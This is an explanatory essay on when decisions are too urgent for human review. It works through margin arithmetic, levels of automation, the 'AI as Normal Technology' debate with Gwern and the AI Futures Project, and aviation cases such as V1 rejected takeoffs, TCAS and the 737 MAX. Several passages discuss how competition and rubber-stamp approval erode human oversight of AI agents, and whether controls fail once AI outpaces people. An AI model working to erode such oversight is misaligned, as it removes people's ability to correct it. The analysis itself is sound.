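# Speed and Human Review in Automated Systems: When Decisions Are Urgent and When They Can Wait

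## What makes a decision time-critical?

Human review of an automated system means a person approves, stops or checks what a machine decides. Chemical plants, banks, hospitals and railways all rely on some form of it, and so do companies that give office work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A computer can act within thousandths of a second, while a person needs at least seconds and often hours. Designers who want to remove the person commonly give this difference as their reason.

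A decision is time-critical when a person cannot reliably make it and carry it out while action can still work. This depends on how much time the situation allows as well as on how fast the person is. If the situation leaves an hour, a computer that answers in a millisecond has no useful advantage over a person who answers in ten minutes.

### Time available, time needed and margin

Time available is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still works. Time needed is the time a person takes to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide and act. The margin is what remains:

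margin = time available − time needed

In an invented case, the outlet of a storage tank jams while liquid keeps flowing in. The tank will overflow 40 minutes after the level gauge starts to climb. The alarm takes 2 minutes to sound because it first rules out a false reading. The operator needs 12 minutes to find the fault and decide to cut off the inflow, and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. The time needed is 2 + 12 + 3 = 17 minutes, so the margin is 40 − 17 = 23 minutes. That is enough time for the operator to walk over and look at the tank or call a colleague before deciding.

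Suppose the alarm is badly set and takes 25 minutes to sound. The total becomes 25 + 12 + 3 = 40 minutes, which leaves no margin, even though the liquid rises no faster and the operator is no slower. Someone who looked only at the last 15 minutes would conclude that the emergency was too fast for people and might propose an automatic valve, when a better alarm would restore 23 minutes. It is therefore worth checking which of these times caused the shortage before concluding that a person is too slow.

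Nuclear regulators use nearly the same calculation. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to judge whether plant crews can carry out the manual actions needed in a fire. It counts available time from the cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody acts. The time the crew needs has two parts. Diagnosis time covers working out that an action is necessary and deciding to take it. Implementation time covers the action itself, including fetching tools, walking to the right room and checking that the action worked, which are easy to forget when estimating at a desk. Because available time starts at the cue, a late alarm shortens it instead of lengthening the time needed, but the margin is the same.

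A margin above zero does not guarantee that a person will act in time. The NRC calls an action feasible if a crew can do it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. Drills also tend to overstate how well crews will perform, because they leave out smoke, noise and stiff valve wheels.

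In 2004 the commission looked for data on how much extra time is enough, found none that fitted, and asked six experts to estimate it. In one of their scenarios, a fire threatened a plant's cooling-water system. The drill took 24 minutes, and the experts estimated that the response to a real fire would take between 28 and 46. They agreed that the time available should be at least twice the time shown in the drill. The tank meets this standard, since twice 17 minutes is 34. It would fail if it overflowed in 30 minutes, even though the margin would still be 13 minutes. The doubling rule rests on expert judgment, and the commission published it as an illustration, with a warning against applying it everywhere. Other designers prefer a fixed allowance, such as the 30 minutes common in nuclear plants.

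A more exact approach treats both the time required and the time available as uncertain. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes work for the NRC on estimating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. A single figure for the time required can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions, as *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) points out.

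The tank shows how large that hidden risk can be. If it overflows after 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the operator takes 17 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6, the average margin is 3 minutes. If the two times are also independent and normally distributed, the margin has a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2 minutes, and the operator is too late in roughly one case out of three. If the tank took 40 minutes on average to overflow, with the same spread, the operator would be too late in fewer than one case in a thousand. A decision is therefore time-critical when its margin is zero or negative, and also when the margin is positive but too small to rely on.

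### Latency, throughput and the source of the deadline

People who call a process "too slow" may mean its latency, which is how long one decision takes from start to finish, or its throughput, which is how many decisions it completes in a given period. A claims clerk who spends 6 minutes on each file has a latency of 6 minutes and a throughput of 10 files an hour. Ten such clerks finish 100 files an hour, but each file still takes 6 minutes. Hiring more clerks will therefore help clear a backlog, but it won't get a file decided within 5 minutes.

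In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Susser (2022) similarly distinguishes how long automated judgments take from how often they are made, and notes that shorter judgments allow more of them per hour. High volume can also cause delay, because files wait in a queue when they arrive faster than clerks can finish them. But more clerks will shorten that wait, so a queue is weak evidence that the decision itself must be made faster than a person can make it.

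Deadlines also differ in their source. The tank's deadline is physical and can't be negotiated, because it depends on the inflow. A trader's deadline comes from competition, because an order has to arrive before rivals' orders to get a good price. A trader who slows down alone risks losing the trade, but an exchange could slow all traders at once.

Contracts can also set deadlines. When Indiana automated enrolment for welfare, the contract made call-centre response time a key measure of performance but left out the accuracy of decisions. Susser, who takes the case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, reports that the targets gave workers a reason to close cases early. Applicants had an interest in a quick answer, but presumably only if it was correct. Other deadlines come from little more than habit or what the equipment allows. Credit bureaus used to update a borrower's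 score about once a month and now adjust it constantly, though no emergency seems to have required the change.

A deadline that people have chosen can still be a good one. The US Constitution guarantees defendants a speedy trial, partly because they may be in jail while they wait, and courts accept that some relevant information will go unheard as a result. Unlike the tank's deadline, this one can be reopened, and someone can ask what harm another week would do. Engineers of real-time computers also distinguish deadlines by what happens when they are missed. A result that misses a soft deadline still has some use, while missing a hard deadline can be disastrous, as when the signal at a level crossing turns red after the train has arrived.

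### Safe states

Some systems have a safe state, a condition in which people can hold the system while they think, without the harm growing. A train can be stopped by its driver or an automatic brake, and the signallers can then spend an hour working out what went wrong while the passengers are only delayed. An aircraft in flight has no safe state. It cannot stop, and even circling at a steady height burns fuel, so its crew can delay a decision only for a limited time.

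When a system has a safe state, an urgent decision can be split into a quick, simple one to stop and a slower, harder one about what to do next. A machine can make the first and leave the second to a person. In the tank example, a computer could shut the inflow valve as soon as the alarm sounds, and the operator could then have all afternoon to find the fault, provided the upstream equipment can tolerate the interruption.

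Stopping a system is a good default only after somebody has checked what stopping does, because a safe state depends on certain conditions and has to be maintained. The manual actions in the NRC's guide all serve to reach and maintain hot shutdown, in which the reactor no longer sustains its chain reaction but its coolant stays hot. The fuel still gives off heat, which the crew has to keep removing. A train that has stopped in a smoke-filled tunnel is not in a safe state.

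### Who waits for whom

The usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and machines comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Its scale of automation runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. Most of the levels concern how many options the computer offers or how much it tells people, but three differ in who waits for whom.

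| Level | Arrangement | Who waits | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prior approval | The machine waits for the person | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Timed veto | The machine waits until a deadline | The machine acts |
| 7 | Action followed by notice | Nobody | The machine has already acted |

If the computer at the tank needs prior approval to close the valve, the tank overflows when the operator is at lunch. A timed veto removes that danger because the computer closes the valve unless the operator objects before a countdown ends. Of the 40 minutes before the tank overflows, the alarm uses 2 and the valve another 3, so the countdown can last at most 35. It should last at least 12, because the operator needs that long to understand the fault. If the tank overflowed in 15 minutes, the countdown could last at most 10, and the operator would have to decide whether to object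 before understanding the fault. A timed veto therefore helps when the operator is absent, but not when the operator is present and has too little time.

At level 7, the system closes the valve immediately and informs the operator. The scale doesn't require anyone to check the decision. If someone does check it afterward, this is later review, which works best for reversible actions, meaning those that someone can undo within a stated time and with little effort or harm. For example, an operator can reopen a valve but can't recover liquid that the plant has released into a river.

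Inagaki holds that the human keeps final authority only up to level 5, and that level 6 therefore breaks the principle of human-centred automation, which always gives a person the last word. His example of level 6 is a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes over if the pilot does not respond. This seems right about formal authority, but the boundary looks less sharp in practice, because an operator with 30 minutes to veto an action arguably has more say than one with ten seconds to approve a proposal that takes 12 minutes to check.

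A 2001 study by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, which Inagaki summarises, gives a little evidence on how the three levels compare. They simulated part of an emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, in which a person or the automated system has to cut off the coolant flow at a particular pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The study does not rank the levels for safety, because the operators were also simulated and neither measure shows whether closing the pipe was right.

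Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, and argues that designers should seek a high level of both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whom Inagaki follows, distinguish between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allow each its own level of automation. In the tank example, suppose a computer traces the fault and cuts the time the operator needs from 12 minutes to 4. Even with the badly set alarm, the margin rises from zero to 8 minutes, and the operator still decides what to do. That margin may well be too small to rely on, but automating the diagnosis can sometimes preserve an approval step that a shortage of time seemed to rule out.

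### When the decision is about a person

Susser's main argument is that the speed of a judgment matters to the people it concerns. A camera can establish from a single moment that a driver was speeding, but most conduct takes longer to judge. Susser imagines a public message in which someone angrily threatens to kill the recipient. Later posts reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the writer to a surprise party. A filter that rules on the message before it appears can't use those posts because they don't exist yet. An informed judgment has to wait for them, however fast the computer or reviewer is.

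Waiting can also do harm, since some threats are real. Susser accepts that shielding people from hatred and abuse is a worthy aim, and that more time will not always help, because friends often leave the context unsaid. He argues only that designers should weigh speed against accuracy and fairness instead of assuming that speed has no drawbacks.

People also need time to respond to a judgment. Someone whose score changes with every transaction has less chance to notice a mistake and correct it before it affects them. Institutions can also favour some people with slower decisions. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Facebook gave politicians and celebrities a slower review, with extra layers of trained staff, before it removed their posts. Susser compares this with lenders who fit cars with devices that can disable them remotely as soon as a borrower misses a payment. They use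 the devices mainly on borrowers with poor credit, while those with better scores get time to catch up. A missed payment does not become irrecoverable overnight, so no physical deadline forced the lenders to act at once, and they could have given every borrower that time.

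## Do most decisions outside combat leave time for a person?

If most decisions outside combat leave plenty of time, speed alone is seldom a good reason to remove the person who makes or checks them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades, and say people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Only a few sentences of the essay concern speed, but much of the rest depends on them, because nobody could control the machines if a lot of important work had to happen faster than people can follow.

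### The argument step by step

The argument about speed runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines are much faster than people, but few real tasks need that speed.
2. Where a task does need it, engineers can build a narrow automatic device to handle the fast part.
3. The decisions that remain are slow enough for people to make well.
4. People can therefore keep control of the system as a whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not spell out step 3, but the conclusion depends on it.

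Their idea of speed covers both quick reactions, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, and long chains of calculation, as in chess. Computers are so far ahead at chess that a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's move. A positive margin, as defined earlier, means only that a person could decide in time, not that they would decide well. A grandmaster with a week for every move would have an enormous margin and would still lose to a good chess program.

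A narrow device works because people make its decision in advance. An engineer has months to choose the reading at which a reactor shuts itself down and to test the mechanism. The device then reacts in a fraction of a second, with no further judgment required. This works only if someone knows the right response beforehand and that response leaves the system safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people have time to supervise a system, which is a weaker claim than that they have time to approve each of its actions. They call prior approval of every action an extreme form of oversight, and expect that either reviewers will approve actions without properly checking them or a competitor with a less safe system will win the business. If an AI agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to check each, an hour of the agent's work takes ten hours to review. They prefer periodic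 audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks abnormal, automatic cut-outs that stop a system at a set limit, and designs that make actions reversible. A system could also pass its riskiest or least certain decisions to a person.

They also leave out military AI altogether, because it involves classified capabilities and what they call "unique dynamics".

### How a slow step limits a fast process

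The essayist Gwern Branwen reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In this vocabulary, a tool AI only gives advice, which a person then carries out, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expects agents to displace tools, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. According to this law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow come to take up nearly all the time. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes k times faster, then

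overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program, which buys and sells within fractions of a second. A human overseer accounts for half the latency of each decision, so h is 0.5. If the program becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if the program took no time at all, the process would be only twice as fast as at the start.

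Suppose the person and the program each take 10 seconds, which is far slower than any trading firm would accept. The table shows what happens to the process as the program gets faster while the person still takes 10 seconds.

| Program's time | Person's time | Total | Total without the person | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s | 2 times |
| 1 s | 10 s | 11 s | 1 s | 11 times |
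| 0.1 s | 10 s | 10.1 s | 0.1 s | 101 times |

Suppose a program and a person each spend 10 seconds on a task, for a total of 20 seconds. Making the program 100 times faster cuts the total only to 10.1 seconds, and the person accounts for 99% of that time. Removing the person would then make the process 101 times faster, compared with twice as fast before the program improved. Gwern infers that a firm might well accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects, so long as it is much faster or cheaper.

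But in every row, removing the person saves the same 10 seconds. Whether those seconds matter depends on how much someone loses for each second the action waits. At the storage tank, saving 10 seconds makes no difference, however fast the computer has become, because the operator has 23 minutes to spare. The same 10 seconds may be decisive for a trader racing rivals. Amdahl's law describes how fast a process can run, not how urgent a situation is. The pressure to remove the person grows only if someone gains by finishing sooner, or finishing more, than a competitor, so it can arise even where there is no physical deadline.

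A firm that wants higher throughput can keep human review and add reviewers, because Amdahl's law applies only to a single chain of steps, and reviewers can work on separate decisions at the same time. But if each review takes 10 seconds, the firm would need 100 reviewers to keep up with a program that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the objection to human review would then be the cost of their wages.

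The same law can also count against removing people. If a clerk approves an application in 10 minutes and the applicant then waits three weeks for a building permit, removing the clerk saves almost no time. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly report, in a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" published in their newsletter of the same name, that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back, while regulation and other outside constraints still cause the real delays. They give no figures, and the effect presumably varies a good deal between industries.

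### Whether rules can hold off competition

Gwern disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than their conclusions suggest. Both sides expect competition to push human approval aside. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* says that law, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop the change, but that "the pressure will always be there". Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in the rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies, which once competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the cost of accidents. They argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear that cost. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

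This is encouraging, but four companies are a small sample, and the case of the fourth, Tesla, is unresolved. Cars also crash in public, where regulators and customers can see them. An office worker who approves an AI agent's output without reading it leaves a record that looks like careful review. Regulators would find that much harder to detect, so a rule requiring approval might well stay in force after workers had stopped reading what they approve.

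Rules can also slow all competitors at once, as an exchange can do by slowing all its traders. The September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology notes that competition in law and scientific research is strong enough for gains from AI to feed an arms race that brings society little benefit. If two law firms start answering each other's filings in an hour instead of a week, neither gains an advantage. Where that is true, the public would lose little from a rule that restored the week.

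### Critics and replies

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, replied to *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues argue that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. Their essay cites a medical survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

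Neither set of numbers measures how often anyone has removed human approval. For example, a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan and then signs the prescription has adopted AI quickly but still makes the decision.

A more damaging objection, made in the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that AI has become more skilled than people even at tasks where nobody was short of time. In predicting the shapes of proteins, people levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems now also prove theorems that had occupied mathematicians for years. According to the essay, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, although the person had stopped helping by about 2013. Gwern puts the change earlier and notes that by about 2007 people were losing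 games for their computers through mistakes as small as a misplaced mouse click.

If this is right, a reviewer may have hours to spare and still make decisions worse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect chess to be the exception. In forecasting elections, for instance, they think trained people with simple tools already come close to the best possible performance, which leaves AI little room to do better. That prediction may soon fail. The 2026 essay cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The examples of proteins and theorems are less troubling for human control than they look, because checking a result can be much easier than finding it. A biologist can test a predicted structure in the laboratory, a mathematician can run a proof through checking software, and in these fields the delay does no serious harm.

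Checking is not always easier. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool because they need only judge whether its output makes sense in a wider context they know. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so an officer who checks it properly has to spend the time and attention that the police adopted the tool to save. The paper does not measure this, but its argument exposes a gap in the reactor example. A shutdown device has one trigger and one response, and few people would describe a general-purpose AI agent that way. The argument also shows how human review can fail without an emergency, when the officer has enough time to check but the employer wants that time used for something else.

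The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are useful while AI remains close to human ability, but expects them to fail once AI systems are more capable than people and much faster. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres and nuclear weapons, but did not agree on whether controls would work on much stronger AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

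The signatories of the joint statement wrote that AI would not work autonomously for long periods until it could do virtually everything that people can. That expectation soon became outdated. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and colleagues were describing in *AI as Normal Technology* mounting evidence that agents can already work for very long periods on certain tasks. Long runs do not make any decision more urgent, but they leave more work to check at the end and make frequent pauses for approval more disruptive.

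Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in the same newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan say their case for slow economic change rests on how long organisations take to adopt new tools, and concede that an attacker does not have to go through that process. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, but a criminal can use one against the hospital immediately. In computer security, then, an opponent can shorten the time defenders have, even in peacetime.

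Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to exclude military AI is also open to challenge. The AI Futures Project argues that armed forces now depend on civilian companies for their AI, so military rivalry could stop governments from regulating those companies. If so, the rivalry would weaken the rules that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on elsewhere.

### The contrast with combat

In combat, physical urgency and competition often coincide, and the dispute is over seconds. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the example of Trophy, which protects vehicles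 by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. The group bases the five-second figure partly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars, and says that enough time is necessary but not sufficient for real judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operator of a Patriot missile battery had less than ten seconds before the battery shot down an allied Tornado aircraft. The group also admits that the delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the opposing case mainly on this ground, arguing that adversaries may not wait for a person and that a reviewer who cannot really verify a target adds delay without adding safety. But it also says that people add real value across most defence work, including planning, logistics and personnel.

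### Which premises evidence can test

Researchers can test whether few civilian tasks need faster-than-human reactions by measuring the time available and the time a person needs in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, and counting how often the margin is too small. Narayanan and Kapoor name one task that needs such reactions and do not count the others. The answer also depends on what researchers count. A plant might have thousands of routine decisions for every urgent one, and if the urgent ones cause nearly all the deaths, the fact that most decisions leave time for a person would not be very reassuring.

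The claim that narrow devices can handle the fast part is also empirical. It can be tested against the record of such devices, including the times they acted wrongly or left people with a problem they could no longer solve. Whether people use spare time well is a separate question, because a field could have ample time and excellent automatic devices and still gain nothing from its reviewers. Answering it requires experiments that give some reviewers more time than others.

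Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so no observation will refute it. Researchers need to measure how much of a process's time people take up, what the saved time is worth, and whether firms keep human review when rivals drop it. These measurements would help to resolve the disagreement between Gwern's pessimism and Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in regulation. They could not settle whether a person should keep the final say where a machine alone makes fewer mistakes, because that depends partly on what decision-makers owe the people affected.

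## Which aviation emergencies leave only seconds?

Airline pilots have time to spare for most of a flight, but a few emergencies leave them only seconds. The clearest example is an engine failure during the takeoff run, because the crew works out the deadline before the aircraft moves. Pilots have slightly longer when two aircraft are on a collision course. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 are harder to classify, because the manufacturer had counted on pilots responding immediately, but one of the crews struggled for more than six minutes.

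### Engine failure during the takeoff run

If an engine fails while an aircraft is speeding up on the runway, the crew can either stop or take off on the remaining power. Above a certain speed, which pilots call the decision speed or V1, too little runway is left to stop. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the weather, the length of the runway and whether the aircraft could still lift off with one engine out. The standard rule is to stop if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise to take off and then make an emergency landing.

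The term "decision speed" for V1 is a little misleading, because a pilot who is going to stop must already have started by then, so the decision has to come earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1990) asked for a new official definition making clear that V1 is the "takeoff commitment speed". According to Inagaki, a pilot has only one or two seconds to notice an engine alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles.

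The time a pilot has to respond to an engine failure during takeoff depends on the aircraft's speed. Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots every second even after an engine fails, and the pilot needs 3 seconds to react. If the engine fails at 100 knots, the pilot has 10 seconds before V1, which leaves a margin of 7 seconds. If it fails at 134 knots, the pilot has only 1.5 seconds, which is 1.5 seconds less than the pilot needs. The pilot then starts to brake at 146 knots, about 110 metres past the last safe point, and the brakes have to absorb about 9% more energy than they would from V1.

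Airlines cope with this partly by making most of the decision in advance, as with a reactor's shutdown limit. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, crews normally stop for any significant malfunction while the aircraft is slow. Once it is fast, they stop only for a major problem, such as an engine failure or fire, or one the captain considers just as serious. Many aircraft also suppress minor alerts at high speed, and even a fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet.

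On the Boeing 777, a computer also handles part of the response to an engine failure during the takeoff run, though the pilot still decides whether to stop. The engines are so large that if one fails, the other can swing the aircraft round with more force than a pilot can easily correct. *Challenge toward ultimate safety* (Inagaki, 2002) describes how the computer moves the rudder to keep the aircraft on the runway when the thrust of the two engines differs by more than about 10%.

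### The record of rejected takeoffs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts improper decisions and procedures in rejected takeoffs among the significant contributors to airline accidents worldwide. According to *Takeoff Safety*, a set of slides published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, 76% of rejected takeoffs happen at 80 knots or less and only 2% above 120 knots, but that 2% accounts for most of the accidents in which an aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

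The slides also cover 97 accidents and incidents that followed a rejected takeoff. In 55% of them the crew began to stop after V1, in 25% at or before V1, and in the rest the speed is unknown. These figures suggest that late stops are dangerous, but they don't show how often pilots stop too late, because a late stop that ended well may not have been counted. Only 21% of the 97 crews stopped because of an engine problem, so a computer that made the decision only for engine failures would not have been relevant to most of these cases.

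A study by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2010) opens with a Boeing 747 taking off from Frankfurt in 1993. The crew heard a loud bang, the aircraft swung to the left, and the captain took control and decided to stop. By then the aircraft was travelling at 177 knots, above V1, and could not stop on the remaining runway.

Stopping after V1 is not always a mistake. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer did so believing the aircraft was unsafe to fly. It stopped undamaged with 500 metres of runway left, and the Dutch Safety Board neither blamed nor endorsed the decision. Pilots generally accept that they have good reason to stop at any speed if the aircraft cannot fly, but they find it hard to recognise when that is the case. OPSGROUP, a network for people who work in flight operations, notes that crews often mistake something like a burst tyre for a threat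 to the whole flight. It cites a finding that almost half of high-speed rejected take-offs were wrong, but also a 2017 case in which the crew of an MD-83 airliner was right to stop. A rule against stopping after V1 would prevent many overruns but would occasionally send an unflyable aircraft into the air.

### When the computer should decide

In a 2000 paper, Inagaki used a probability model to examine whether the pilot or the computer should make this choice. The model accounts for false alerts from the engine sensor. It also accounts for a pilot who misreads the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure, and for one who hesitates because the alert might be false. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki then compared the expected losses after an alert under each option.

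A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the answer can change with speed. Suppose that one alert in ten is false, that the computer stops the aircraft at every alert, and that the pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates one time in five.

| When the alert comes | Cost of an unnecessary stop | Cost of hesitating | Expected loss if the computer decides | Expected loss if the pilot decides |
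|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| Just below V1 | 5 | 20 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

The pilot does better far below V1, where hesitating does no harm and the computer makes some unnecessary stops. Just below V1, a pilot who hesitates may begin stopping too late, so the computer does better. But this depends on the numbers used. If an unnecessary stop at high speed counted as a loss of 50 instead of 5, the computer's expected loss would be 5 and the pilot should decide there too.

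Inagaki similarly concludes that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances. Inagaki therefore rejects both full automation of the decision and a rule that always leaves it to the pilot. This is a proof about a model, so it cannot show how often real pilots hesitate or how reliable a real sensor would be.

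A default rule can also reduce the harm from hesitation while leaving the decision to the pilot. Inagaki (2001), in *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, argues that pilots who get an engine alert during the takeoff run and have no time to check it should treat it as false and continue, because they may pass V1 while still wondering whether it is true. Airlines already teach this. If such a default cut the loss from hesitating in the table from 20 to 2, the pilot's expected loss just below V1 would be 0.4, slightly less than the computer's. Inagaki nonetheless concludes from models and experiments that safety sometimes requires automation at level 6 or above, where the machine can act without a person's agreement.

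Better displays might also help. An "Engine Failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and found it more effective than the usual warning. But with a V1 of 140 knots, "Abort" is right at 138 knots and wrong a second later, so they proposed a display that would also show how quickly the advice was expiring.

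According to Inagaki's later summary, these experiments also showed that a better display alone was not enough, and that people made more accurate decisions when authority could pass between them and the computer. The summary doesn't give the size of the gain, so it is hard to judge whether it would justify taking the decision away from pilots.

Pilots might also not accept the change. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked people to rate their trust in automation that acted without letting them intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was perfectly reliable, but tended to fall when it was highly reliable and occasionally wrong. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation and it was right. Any engine sensor will sometimes be wrong, and a pilot who resisted the computer's action at V1 could create more danger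 than if either the pilot or the computer had acted alone.

### Collision warnings in the air

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft once a second and uses the replies to predict their paths. If another aircraft may come too close, TCAS alerts the pilots, typically about 40 seconds before the closest approach, so they can look for it. If the danger remains, TCAS issues an instruction such as "climb", called a resolution advisory, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

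The designers assumed that pilots would start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if TCAS changed its advisory. Suppose an advisory comes 15 seconds before the closest approach and the aircraft can climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time needed to reach that rate, a pilot who reacts in 5 seconds gains 250 feet, and one who takes 10 seconds gains 125.

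Five seconds may be enough time for a pilot to follow a TCAS instruction, but hardly enough to check it. TCAS has already diagnosed the problem and chosen the response, which the pilot mostly just carries out. Pilots may disregard an advisory if they are certain that it is wrong, and some advisories are unnecessary. For example, an aircraft flying level at 29,000 feet may get one because another is climbing towards it, even though the other crew plans to level off at 28,000 feet. TCAS does not take that plan into account. According to Inagaki, designers left the final decision to the pilot because of such limits.

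A default is harder to choose in flight than on the runway. Inagaki (2001) recommends that pilots obey a warning that the ground is too close even if they cannot confirm it, because an unnecessary climb only costs money, while wrongly ignoring the warning can end in a crash. He gives no firm answer for collision warnings from TCAS. An unnecessary manoeuvre takes the aircraft off the path that controllers assigned and, in crowded airspace, may bring it close to other aircraft.

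On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, although both had TCAS and the systems had coordinated their advisories. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but descended, as an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew was also descending, following its own TCAS advisory. Coordinated advisories work only if both crews follow them, so a pilot who uses independent judgment can make them fail.

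*Improvement of Safety Through Automation* (Inagaki, 2008) reports that the rules changed after a near miss over the Japanese city of Yaizu in January 2001, and pilots are now in principle expected to follow TCAS. On some Airbus aircraft, including the A350, the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself, though the crew can disconnect it. This removes the five-second delay, but it also means the aircraft will follow an unnecessary advisory unless a pilot intervenes.

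### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the cases so far, a computer might make up for a slow pilot, but in the two 737 MAX crashes an automatic function created the emergency. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It could be set off by a high reading from either of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

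The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS acting by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. On this basis it rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

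Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. The testers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But the testers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, so the pilots did not experience the warnings it would also have set off. These were a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit did not match.

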